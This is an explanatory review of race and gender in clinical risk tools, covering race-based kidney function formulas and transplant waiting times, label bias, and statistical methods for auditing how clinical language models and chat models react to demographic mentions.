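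In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that all laboratories switch to a new version of the formula, refitted without race. OPTN, the network that runs the US transplant waiting list, banned race-based eGFR from its rules in July 2022. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that since January 2023, hospitals have had to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates already on the list whom the old formula had delayed.

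The corrections show how much one multiplier mattered. Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates, 56,344 of them Black (HCPLive, 2026). By June 2025, according to HealthDay, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The researchers linked the policy to a rise in transplants among Black candidates. After the first year, OPTN (2024) had already counted 2,867 transplants among people with restored time, though some of them would have received a kidney anyway.

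*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 received extra time, while 104 lacked the old laboratory records needed to prove their case and nine had died.

The same multiplier helped Black patients in other decisions. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, point out that doctors withhold metformin, a valuable diabetes drug, from patients with a low eGFR, so the multiplier let more Black patients have it. Removing it may also lead doctors to reduce Black patients' chemotherapy doses and to reject more Black people as kidney donors. They cite a 2021 analysis in which many formulas without race misclassified more patients than formulas with race did. The exception was a new formula based on cystatin C, a different substance in the blood. The same change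 in an estimate can therefore harm patients in one decision and help them in another.

### The case for leaving race out

Vyas and colleagues accept that race often correlates with outcomes, but they object that developers put the correlation into a tool without knowing what explains it. If Black patients do worse because of racism, adjusting for race does nothing about the cause, and it adds to the harm if it makes doctors less likely to offer them a treatment.

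Their examples show how casually some of these terms were added. The American Heart Association's score for the risk of death in heart failure added three points for any patient who was not Black, without giving a reason. Black patients therefore got lower scores, which could mean less specialist care. A score for kidney stones also added three points, out of 13, for patients who were not Black, but a later validation found that race did not predict stones. A calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean roughly halved the predicted odds of success for Black and Hispanic women. Marital status and insurance had also predicted success in the underlying study, but the developers left those out and kept race.

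Most of the harms that Vyas and colleagues describe were possible but unmeasured when they wrote. The clearest confirmation since then has come from the kidney waiting list. Vyas and colleagues do not want doctors to ignore race, which they consider vital for tracking inequality. Before a clinical tool adjusts for race, they ask for robust evidence, a plausible causal mechanism, and a judgement on whether the adjustment would relieve or worsen inequities.

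KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. The American Heart Association's newer equations for cardiovascular risk do not use race, and *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided against using race to interpret lung tests.

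### The case for sometimes keeping it

In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski rejects the demand for a causal mechanism. He argues that a doctor choosing a treatment needs an accurate estimate of risk, which a correlation is enough to provide. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of its predictive power comes from genes and how much from a shared environment. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) likewise argues that people who object to using race because it is a social construct have not made clear why that should disqualify it as a predictor.

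The argument has a simple mathematical core. Let x be the information doctors always use, z an extra item such as race, and W(d, x, z) a patient's expected well-being under treatment d. Then, averaging over z,

average of [max over d of W(d, x, z)] ≥ max over d of [average of W(d, x, z)]

A doctor who knows a patient's race (z) as well as their other characteristics (x) can pick the best treatment for each value of z. If she doesn't know z, she has to pick one treatment for everybody with the same x. Knowing z can't make her decisions worse on average, because she could always ignore it. Manski concludes that removing race would harm patients of all races.

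The inequality is correct, but only if the risk estimates are accurate, doctors act purely in each patient's interest, and one patient's treatment does not affect another's. The kidney stone score fails the first condition, and organ allocation fails the last, because a kidney given to one patient can't go to another. Manski himself quotes a warning that an algorithm predicting a biased target stays biased whatever its inputs.

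*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) gives a more specific reason to keep race: the rest of the record may be less reliable for Black patients. The study covered 77,836 adults in the southern US, 69.1% of them Black. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants developed the disease more often. More of them also didn't know their family history.

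Among White participants, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by a factor of 1.74. Among Black participants, the factor was 0.98, so family history had almost no predictive value. A race-blind model has to apply a single factor to everyone, here 1.26, and it treats the absence of a family history as equally strong evidence of lower risk for everyone. When Zink and colleagues let the model use race, Black participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk. Leaving race out would have sent fewer Black people for screening, which is the harm that Vyas and colleagues want to prevent.

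The model's AUROC for Black participants rose only from 60.8% to 61.1%, so neither version ranked people well. Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment may fail elsewhere, for example if the outcome is biased. But their mechanism matters for models that read clinical notes, because the quality of a recorded history depends on who asked and how carefully. A model that gives less weight to "no family history" in a Black patient's note may have correctly learned that this history is less reliably recorded for Black patients.

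### How much race adds to a prediction

Both sides of the debate over using race in clinical predictions have tended to argue more about whether it improves them than about how many patients would get different care. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) calculated how many would. Without race, the predicted risks were far off for some groups, but 98% of people would have received the same recommendation for cardiovascular disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer.

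The rest were close to the threshold, where treating and not treating are about equally good. The gain from using race was 2.0, 0.49 and 1.76 units of net benefit per 10,000 people, where one unit is worth as much as correctly treating one ill person with no offsetting harm. No group gained more than 17 units per 10,000. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) put the gain at about $1.50 per person, assuming that a screening test costs $100. Manski's inequality still holds, but the harm he predicts looks small for most decisions of this type.

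Using race offers the most benefit when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest cardiovascular risk could have statins, using race would gain Black patients about 80 units per 10,000, because the cut-off would then exclude many people who clearly needed the drug. *Predictably unequal* argues that using race is also most ethically troubling when treatment is rationed, since moving one person up a list for a donor organ moves another down. Helping a patient decide whether she herself wants a statin raises no such conflict.

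These figures assume that the models with race are correct. Coots and colleagues warn that if doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group, adding race could make the predictions worse. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares emergency department models trained with and without race and concludes that those with race may underestimate the need for admission in some groups. Admission is a doctor's decision, so a model trained to predict it also learns doctors' habits. The study suggests using race to check models for unfairness rather than to make the predictions.

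Sometimes a better clinical variable removes the need for race. The first version of UTICalc, which estimates a child's risk of urinary infection, gave Black children a lower risk. In 2022 its developers removed race and added two inputs, a previous urinary infection and a fever lasting at least 48 hours. The calculator still detected about 95% of infections, and its detection rates for Black and other children were closer. Among 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and seven no longer did. Among 180 other children, eight newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Anderson and colleagues found no significant change in expected outcomes overall or in the gap between the groups, though a sample this small could easily miss one.

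The two camps are closer on this than their rhetoric suggests. Manski and Mullahy told The EduLedger that medicine needs race only until researchers can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution. David Jones, who co-wrote *Hidden in Plain Sight*, objects even to temporary use because it sets a precedent for thinking that "race is real". Risk calculations can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how medicine affects the rest of society.

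### A test for a reaction

Critics can find and dispute a race term in a formula because it is a published number. A language model has no such number for its reaction to gender or ethnicity, and that reaction can differ from one disease to the next, so somebody has to judge each reaction separately. Four requirements follow from the cases above.

A model should react to gender or ethnicity only if there is a known mechanism or sound evidence for a difference between the groups, and no better variable is available, either in the note or through a simple question or test. The reaction should go in the direction that the evidence supports, and its size should be proportionate. If good studies find that otherwise similar patients in one group have twice the odds of a disease, a predicted risk of 10% should rise to about 18%, and a rise to 35% would be too large.

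| Reaction | Mechanism or evidence | Direction | Better variable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" lowers the risk of urinary infection | Anatomy | Right | None that replaces it | Justified if the size fits |
| "African American" makes "no family history" of colorectal cancer less reassuring | Zink and colleagues | Right | A carefully taken family history | Justified until someone takes one |
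| "African American" raises the probability of hypertension | Higher rates in the US, mostly for social reasons | Right | Blood pressure readings | Unjustified if the note has good readings |
| "Transgender" lowers the probability of most diagnoses | None | Wrong | Age, organs and hormone treatment | Unjustified |
| Ethnicity changes pain relief for the same fracture | None | No direction is right | The patient's reported pain | Unjustified |

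A model can also fail the test by not reacting. If it gives men and women the same probability of prostate cancer, it has ignored a difference that meets all four requirements.

Doctors should write down how they expect the model to react before anyone runs it. If they saw the result first, they could find a plausible mechanism for almost anything, as the muscle-mass explanation for the kidney formula shows.

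## Why might a more accurate model react more?

PubMedBERT scored highest in van Aken and colleagues' comparison, and it reacted most strongly to mentions of gender and ethnicity when predicting diagnoses. That may be a coincidence, since its lead over CORe was tiny. But there are also reasons to expect a more accurate model to react more. The main one is that a demographic mention often helps to predict what a hospital records, even when the record is wrong. Much of the evidence for these reasons comes from outside clinical text.

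### Mentions help predict the records

Developers train a model to match recorded outcomes and then test it on other records from the same source. Suppose doctors record kidney disease in 12% of one group and 10% of another, among patients whose notes are otherwise alike. A model matches these records better by predicting 12% and 10% than by predicting 11% for everyone. Its test score improves whether the gap comes from biology, poverty or doctors' habits.

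The Brier score shows how large the improvement is. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, so lower is better. If a group makes up a share s of all patients, and its recorded rate differs from everyone else's by d, then using the mention lowers the Brier score by

s(1 − s)d²

With two equal groups and a difference of two percentage points, the improvement in Brier score is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001. When one patient in ten has the disease, a model that predicts 10% for everyone has a Brier score of 0.09, so using the mention improves the score by about a tenth of one percent.

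A model gains almost no accuracy by reacting to mentions of a very rare group. Only seven training notes, about one in 5,000, described a patient as transgender. If such mentions are about as rare in the test notes, accounting for even a 30-point difference in the recorded rate would lower the Brier score by only 0.00002. PubMedBERT's reaction to the word can hardly have contributed to its higher score, so the reaction needs another explanation.

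In machine learning, *spurious correlations* are links between the right answer and features that don't cause it, such as the water behind a boat in a photograph. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a type of regression model, that relying on such a feature can lower the error on new data from the same source. The proof covers simplified models, so it doesn't show how much a real clinical model gains.

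*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimated the risk of diabetes for about 18,000 American adults in a national health survey. A model that used only age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for White people. For instance, it gave a 30-year-old Asian person with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, although close to 2% of such people had diabetes. Adding race and ethnicity removed these errors, so the more accurate model was also the more sensitive one. Its reaction was justified because diabetes was measured partly by a blood test that everyone in the survey took.

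However, that model had only three inputs. A 400-word admission note already contains symptoms, medicines and past illnesses, so a demographic mention adds less information. The mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of input, so it must operate in clinical text to some degree, but the survey can't show how strong it is there.

### When the records are wrong for one group

Label bias makes the same mechanism harmful. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large and 20% of each has a disease, but doctors record only half of the cases in group B. The records then show the disease in 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Here are the Brier scores of three possible models, first against the records and then against the true disease:

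| Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Brier score on the records | Brier score on true disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.1250 | 0.1650 |
| 15% | 15% | 0.1275 | 0.1625 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.1300 | 0.1600 |

The records show the disease in 15% of all patients, so the middle row's score on the records is 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275. The disease is actually present in 20%, so the true score is 0.20 × 0.85² + 0.80 × 0.15² = 0.1625.

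The model that reacts to group membership looks most accurate when judged against the records but is the worst at predicting the disease, while the model that gives everyone the correct 20% risk looks least accurate. AUROC is misleading in the same way. Against the records, the model that separates the groups has an AUROC of about 60%, compared with 50% for a model that gives everyone the same risk. Against true disease, both have an AUROC of 50%, because a patient's group does not help predict who is ill.

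If the hospital tests everyone whose predicted risk is above 12%, switching from the 15% model to the higher-scoring one means that nobody in group B gets a test. Doctors then find even fewer of group B's cases, and the next set of training records is more biased than the last. A larger test set from the same hospital would give the same wrong ranking of the models, only with more precision.

The diabetes survey provides a real example. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained another model with the same inputs, including race and ethnicity, to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes. Its predicted risks were too low for every group when measured against blood tests and diagnoses together, and the shortfall was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. They suggest that unequal access to doctors partly explains this. Adding race had corrected the predictions when the outcome was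 measured reliably, but it could not correct them when the outcome left out undiagnosed cases.

The clearest case from medical practice is the cost-based tool that Vyas and colleagues criticised. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders can rarely get for a commercial product. Health systems used the tool to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment, and asked the family doctors of those in the top 45% to consider it.

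The tool's developers trained it to predict next year's medical costs as a proxy for illness. Its scores corresponded to similar costs in both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to have average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of their costs underestimated their illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those the tool automatically selected, up from 17.7%.

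They then trained new models on the same data and changed only the outcome:

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

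A buyer who compared these models by how well they found expensive patients would pick the first, which selects the fewest Black patients and finds the least illness. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Predicting a new outcome that combined health with cost then reduced the bias by 84%.

This is strong evidence that a model can predict the wrong outcome accurately and harm one group by doing so. It doesn't show sensitivity to a mention, because race was not among the tool's inputs and swapping a patient's race would have changed nothing. The tool picked up the difference from other data, such as past spending and procedures. A model that reads notes has such data and often a mention of race as well, so it has a more direct way to reproduce the same bias.

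More information can therefore make a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives a rule that a model should not use a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it goes up with the recorded outcome but down with the true one, or the reverse. Suppose 20% of group A had a disease and doctors recorded 20%, while 25% of group B had it and doctors recorded 15%. Group B would look healthier in the records although it was sicker, and a model would do better without information about group membership. The rule is hard to apply because it requires some knowledge of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues developed it with criminal justice in mind, where an arrest stands in for a crime.

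For clinical notes, the evidence about label bias is indirect. Hospitals record deaths reliably but often leave diagnoses out of the coded record, so if label bias caused the reactions, they should be stronger when a model predicts diagnoses than when it predicts death. This seems to be true of PubMedBERT. CORe fits this explanation less well, because it reacted more than PubMedBERT to most mentions when predicting death, where there is little label bias to learn.

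### Do the associations match the notes?

Van Aken and colleagues found that the differences in the models' predictions were about a tenth of those in the data. A newer audit reports that a model's reaction to a mention often goes in the opposite direction to the difference between real patients. This should not happen if models simply copied the patterns in their training notes.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) studied a version of ClinicalBERT pre-trained on notes from the same Boston database. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, blanked out a word such as "agitated" or "requested", and described the patient as a White man, a Black woman and so on. The probability the model gives the missing word measures how strongly it associates that word with each group. Soetan then counted how often each word occurred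 in the notes of real patients from that group.

Of the 32 associations the audit reports as statistically significant, 21 (65.6%) went in the opposite direction to the notes. For Black patients, 12 of 15 did. For example, "requested" occurred 8.46 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.49 times in White patients' notes, yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black man or woman than for a White man. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises inside the model, and that rebalancing the training notes is unlikely to remove it.

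The result is evidence against simple copying, but weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. If the model's associations were unrelated to the word counts, about half would contradict them by chance, and 21 or more of 32 would do so about one time in 18. The counts also seem to come from very little text. All the rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of about 2,100 words, and the rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000. Two of the contradictions depend on "agreed", which had a rate of 5.38 for Black patients and 5.17 for White patients. One fewer occurrence in the sample for Black patients would reverse that comparison. The audit's tables of significant results list 17 associations, not 32.

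A word's overall frequency is also a crude measure of whether it belongs in a particular sentence. The audit tested the model before any fine-tuning, so it does not show how a classifier's predicted risk would change. The associations could come from the general text BERT was trained on earlier, or from chance. Either explanation would weaken the idea that a model reacts to mentions because doing so matches the hospital's records.

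### A handful of examples

A large model can fit a few unusual patients perfectly without learning anything that applies to others like them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this with photographs in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). In one task, the model had to tell whether a celebrity had blond hair. Most of the blond people in the data were women, so gender was a useful shortcut, but it failed for blond men.

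They trained networks of increasing size and gave the rare groups extra weight, so that a mistake on a blond man counted more in training. As the networks grew, the average error fell, but the error for the worst-served group rose from 25.6% in the smallest network to over 60% in large ones. In another task, telling waterbirds from land birds, the worst-served group's error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training example.

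Sagawa and colleagues propose that a small model can't memorise all the exceptions, so it has to learn a pattern that works for common and rare groups alike. In their account, a large model can fit every training example in many ways, and training tends to settle on the one that needs the least memorising. If the shortcut works for nearly everyone, the large model uses it and memorises the few people it fails for. It then gets new members of the rare group wrong, because it has memorised individuals and learned nothing general about the group.

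Simulations supported this account. With 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of which fit the shortcut, the error for the worst group was 28.5% in the best small model and about 55% in large ones. When the groups were the same size, or when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, larger models no longer did worse.

This only loosely matches the case of the seven notes that mention a transgender patient. In the photographs, the model relies on a common feature and memorises the rare exceptions, whereas in the notes the rare word itself seems to have become the shortcut. In both cases, a flexible model can fit a few examples in a way that fails for other people. Model size also can't explain the gap between PubMedBERT and CORe, since both use the same design. The harm from size appeared only when training gave rare groups extra weight. Without that weighting, small and large models both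 did badly on the worst group.

*Your fairness may vary* (2021) found only a low correlation between size and fairness in language models that detect abusive comments. Memorising is a plausible reason for strange reactions to rare words in clinical notes, but none of this evidence shows that a larger or more accurate clinical model memorises more.

### Equal scores, different reactions

The stronger reaction may be an accident of training, not a result of greater accuracy as the explanations so far assume. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. Which of these models the developers get can depend on the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values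 and the order of the training examples.

To test this, they pre-trained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared each model's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating when "woman" became "man", and did the same for many other jobs. They then measured how closely the gaps between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each job. A correlation of 0 would mean that the gaps were unrelated to those shares.

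| Task | Accuracy across 100 models | Correlation with the share of women in each job | Rank correlation between accuracy and that reliance on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.40) |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 (−0.13 to 0.28) |

D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly the same accuracy differed greatly in how much they relied on gender, and concluded that an accurate model does not need strong gender associations. The more accurate models may have relied on gender slightly more in the first task, but both intervals include or touch zero. Reliance on gender depended on the pre-training seed as well as the fine-tuning seed, especially for pronouns, where models from the same pre-training run behaved alike. PubMedBERT, CORe and BioBERT came from three different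 pre-training procedures, and PubMedBERT also has its own vocabulary, so they could react differently to "African American" for reasons unrelated to how well they predict disease.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the researchers changed a gender word and tested enough models to look for a link with accuracy. But the sentences were everyday English. D'Amour and colleagues also tested models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records without free text, using data on 703,782 patients. They trained 15 models with similar scores and then shifted the recorded time of day, which should have had little effect on a patient's risk. Two models that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. A model trained without the time of day scored just as well, so the others relied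 on information they did not need.

Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) provide the closest evidence for clinical notes in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*. They fine-tuned classifiers on the Boston intensive-care notes to predict death and 25 conditions, using 1,000 pairs of random seeds. Models with overall AUROCs within one percentage point of the best differed widely in how well they ranked patients from minority groups.

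Amir and colleagues found no trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy for these groups. Choosing the runs with the best overall score narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served group. However, they measured unequal accuracy, which can change while sensitivity to a mention stays the same. Much of the variation came from small samples. The test set for predicting death had 1,860 White patients and 49 Asian patients. When the researchers cut every group down to the size of the smallest, the results for the large groups varied about as much as those for the small groups.

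Chance variation in training is the most likely explanation for the difference between PubMedBERT and CORe. Their scores are almost equal, and which one reacts more depends on whether they are predicting death or diagnoses. If accuracy drove the reaction, the same model should have reacted more on both tasks. For models in general, label bias is a more serious concern because it does not average out. Developers who repeatedly choose the model that scores highest on biased records will favour models that reproduce the bias.

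### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could run on the notes they already have.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions help predict the records | Remove all demographic mentions and retrain | The score on the same hospital's records falls |
| The records are biased | Retrain on a more reliable outcome, such as a blood test given to everyone | The reaction shrinks or reverses |
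| The group is too rare | Add notes from that group | The reaction shrinks |
| Accident of training | Retrain the same model with many seeds | The reaction varies as much between runs as between models |

Researchers should first retrain the models with different seeds, because this takes relatively little compute and the other results are hard to interpret without it. Fine-tuning PubMedBERT and CORe 20 times each would show whether the gap between them is larger than the gap between two runs of the same model. Having only 49 Asian patients would limit a comparison of real patients but not this test, because researchers can rewrite every note in the test set to describe an Asian patient. However, repeating only the fine-tuning would not measure the effect of the pre-training seed, and repeating the pre-training takes far more compute.

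Researchers would need many more than three models to establish a link between accuracy and how strongly a model reacts to mentions of gender or ethnicity. Even with 100 models, D'Amour and colleagues could only place the correlation for sentence similarity between 0 and 0.4. Researchers would also need to score each model twice, once against the hospital's records and once against a better measure of who was ill. If the models that react more did better on both, the mentions would be providing real medical information, but if they did better only on the records, they would be reproducing the hospital's mistakes.

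## How can sensitivity be measured reliably?

To compare how strongly many models react to a mention, an auditor has to reduce thousands of counterfactual pairs to one number per model. Several methods do this, and they can give very different impressions of the same predictions.

### Shifts, flips and divergence

Suppose a classifier scores four notes twice, once with the word "man" and once with "woman", and a ward flags every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%.

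| Patient | "Man" | "Woman" | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 18% | −4 | −0.25 | Loses the flag |
| 2 | 17% | 21% | +4 | +0.26 | Gains a flag |
| 3 | 2% | 1% | −1 | −0.70 | Same |
| 4 | 50% | 51% | +1 | +0.04 | Same |

Let pᵢ be the predicted risk for patient i in the first version, qᵢ the risk in the second, and n the number of pairs. Then

mean shift = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)

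mean log-odds shift = (1/n) Σᵢ [ln(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)) − ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))]

flip rate = (number of pairs in which the decision changes) / n

The mean shift here is zero because the changes cancel out, but half of the decisions change, so the flip rate is 50%. The mean log-odds shift is −0.16, mostly because of patient 3, whose risk halves but was already too low to act on. An auditor can prevent the cancelling by averaging the absolute shifts, which gives 2.5 points, but that figure no longer shows which group loses.

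The flip rate most closely reflects what happens to patients, but it depends on the threshold for flagging them. If the ward flagged only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the flip rate would be zero. Log-odds are better for comparing models such as PubMedBERT and BioBERT, whose average predictions are far apart.

A chat model may choose among several kinds of advice, so there is no single probability to compare. The auditor can submit each version many times and count how often each answer comes up. One measure of the divergence between the two sets of answers is the total variation distance,

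D = ½ Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of answer k in the two versions. Suppose that in 100 runs the model sends the man to the emergency department 60 times, to his own doctor 30 times and home 10 times, and that the figures for the woman are 50, 30 and 20. D is then half of 10 + 0 + 10 percentage points, or 10 points. That is less impressive than it looks, because two sets of 100 answers to the identical text would differ by about 7 points on average through chance alone.

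An auditor who can see the probability the model gives each possible next word does not need repeated runs. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024) used these probabilities to measure how likely the model was to refuse pain relief when asked yes-or-no questions about it.

Those questions came from an earlier test, *Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey et al., 2021). It has 55 short cases of patients in pain, 50 of which call for an opioid. The researchers gave the patient in each of those 50 a race, a gender and a matching name, and put the cases to GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3's average probability of refusing the opioid was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men. GPT-2 showed a different pattern that mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

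GPT-3's probability of refusing never reached 50%, so its most likely answer was always to treat the patient. The flip rate would therefore have been zero for every group, and the difference between groups was visible only in the probabilities. Both models predate the training that turns a language model into a careful assistant, so the result shows that a model can learn this disparity from text but provides little evidence about current models.

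Comparing every pair among eight groups takes 28 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 76%. Logé and colleagues therefore divided 5% by 28, for a threshold of about 0.2%, and 13 of the GPT-3 comparisons were still significant.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the share of decisions that change when the auditor submits the same text again. For a trained BERT-type classifier, it is practically zero. A chat model usually generates its words partly at random, so it can recommend admitting a patient in one run and sending her home in the next.

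In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often clinical agents change their decisions when the case stays the same. These agents are chat models that work through a case in steps and act at each one. The agent triaged the patient, ordered tests, received the results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed pain relief and wrote up the case. The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything and compared every pair of runs. The decisions of the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 8.7% of the comparisons.

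The disagreement rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, a question for which the prompt gave no criteria. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely for any single decision. The disagreement was also concentrated in 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, while the other 75 came out the same way all ten times.

Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models whose size is public had the lowest and highest floors, so an auditor can't assume that similar models have the same floor. When Bellibatlu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, the floor disappeared for three of the four models they ran on their own computer. A model hosted by an outside company still contradicted itself in 2.3% of comparisons. If doctors will use a model at a higher temperature,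 testing it at zero means testing a different system from the one they will use.

### Why a low flip rate proves little

Suppose an agent admits a patient with probability p in one version of the case and q in the other. If the auditor runs each version once, the decisions differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals

½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

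The flip rate is the average of the two versions' noise floors plus the square of the mention's effect on the chance of admission. If that chance is 30% for one version and 40% for the other, the average noise floor is 45% and the flip rate is 46%. A ten-point difference in the chance of admission therefore raises the flip rate by only one point.

A flip rate at or below the noise floor is therefore no evidence either way about whether the model reacts to the mention. If the auditor has measured the floor for only one version, the flip rate can fall below it even when the effect is large. With p at 60% and q at 80%, the flip rate is 44%, while the floor of the first version alone is 48%.

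The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If the mention has no effect, decisions that differ between the versions are equally likely to change in either direction. McNemar's test calculates how unlikely the observed imbalance would be in that case. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which each version was run once and the mention raised the probability of an action by ten percentage points. The test detected the effect in 94% of audits with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and fewer than 1% with 16.

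They then made the mention raise the probability in half of the cases and lower it in the other half. The flip rate hardly changed, but even with 300 cases the test detected an effect only 5% of the time. To detect opposite shifts, an auditor has to run each case repeatedly, or group the cases by the direction doctors expect and test each group separately.

Their pilot shows how a small audit can mislead. When they changed the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed. When they submitted the White man's description again, 5 of 24 changed. In the original run, one step of the White man's prompt had extra wording, which may have inflated both counts.

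### A large audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews applied many of these lessons in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. The models ranged from small ones that a hospital could run on its own computers to commercial ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

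The models answered the 50 Q-Pain cases and six new ones, though some configurations answered only the new cases. The patient was a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups, and the case either stated the patient's gender and ethnicity or signalled them with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. For the Q-Pain cases, they also chose the dose. The models returned 58,080 responses in total, and the researchers compared the responses for each group with those for a White man in the same case.

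Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 were significant at the 5% level before correction. None remained significant after a study-wide correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. Changing the patient's identity typically changed the answer only half a percentage point more often than repeating the same question did.

A non-significant difference may only mean that the data are noisy, so Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence. In this test, the auditor first chooses a margin, a difference small enough not to matter, and calls two groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within it. All 574 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point. That margin is generous, since it is about half the change that matters to patients with chronic pain (about two points). But for the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238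 differences were also within a quarter of a point.

The opioid results were less precise. For the decision to offer an opioid, 229 of the 238 Q-Pain differences were equivalent within ten percentage points, but only 170 within five. A first round with four models and six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could offer one to other patients at most five percentage points more often.

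Six differences did remain statistically significant after a correction applied separately within each configuration and outcome. All six favoured Black patients, who received higher pain ratings or were offered an opioid more often than the White man. The largest difference in ratings was 0.17 points, too small to matter in practice. The difference in opioid offers was about ten percentage points and occurred in one configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All six differences occurred when the case stated the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that training has made models respond more cautiously to explicit mentions of race, but they did not test this.

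The audit is good evidence that these models do not rate pain lower for women or ethnic minorities in short, clear cases. It was exploratory, because the researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results. It did not test long notes or open-ended advice. It also left out patients for whom the decision to prescribe an opioid is difficult, since every Q-Pain case used warrants one. A model can also pass such a test by making little use of the text it is given. Llama 3.2, for example, gave each of the six new cases one fixed pain rating, whoever the patient was.

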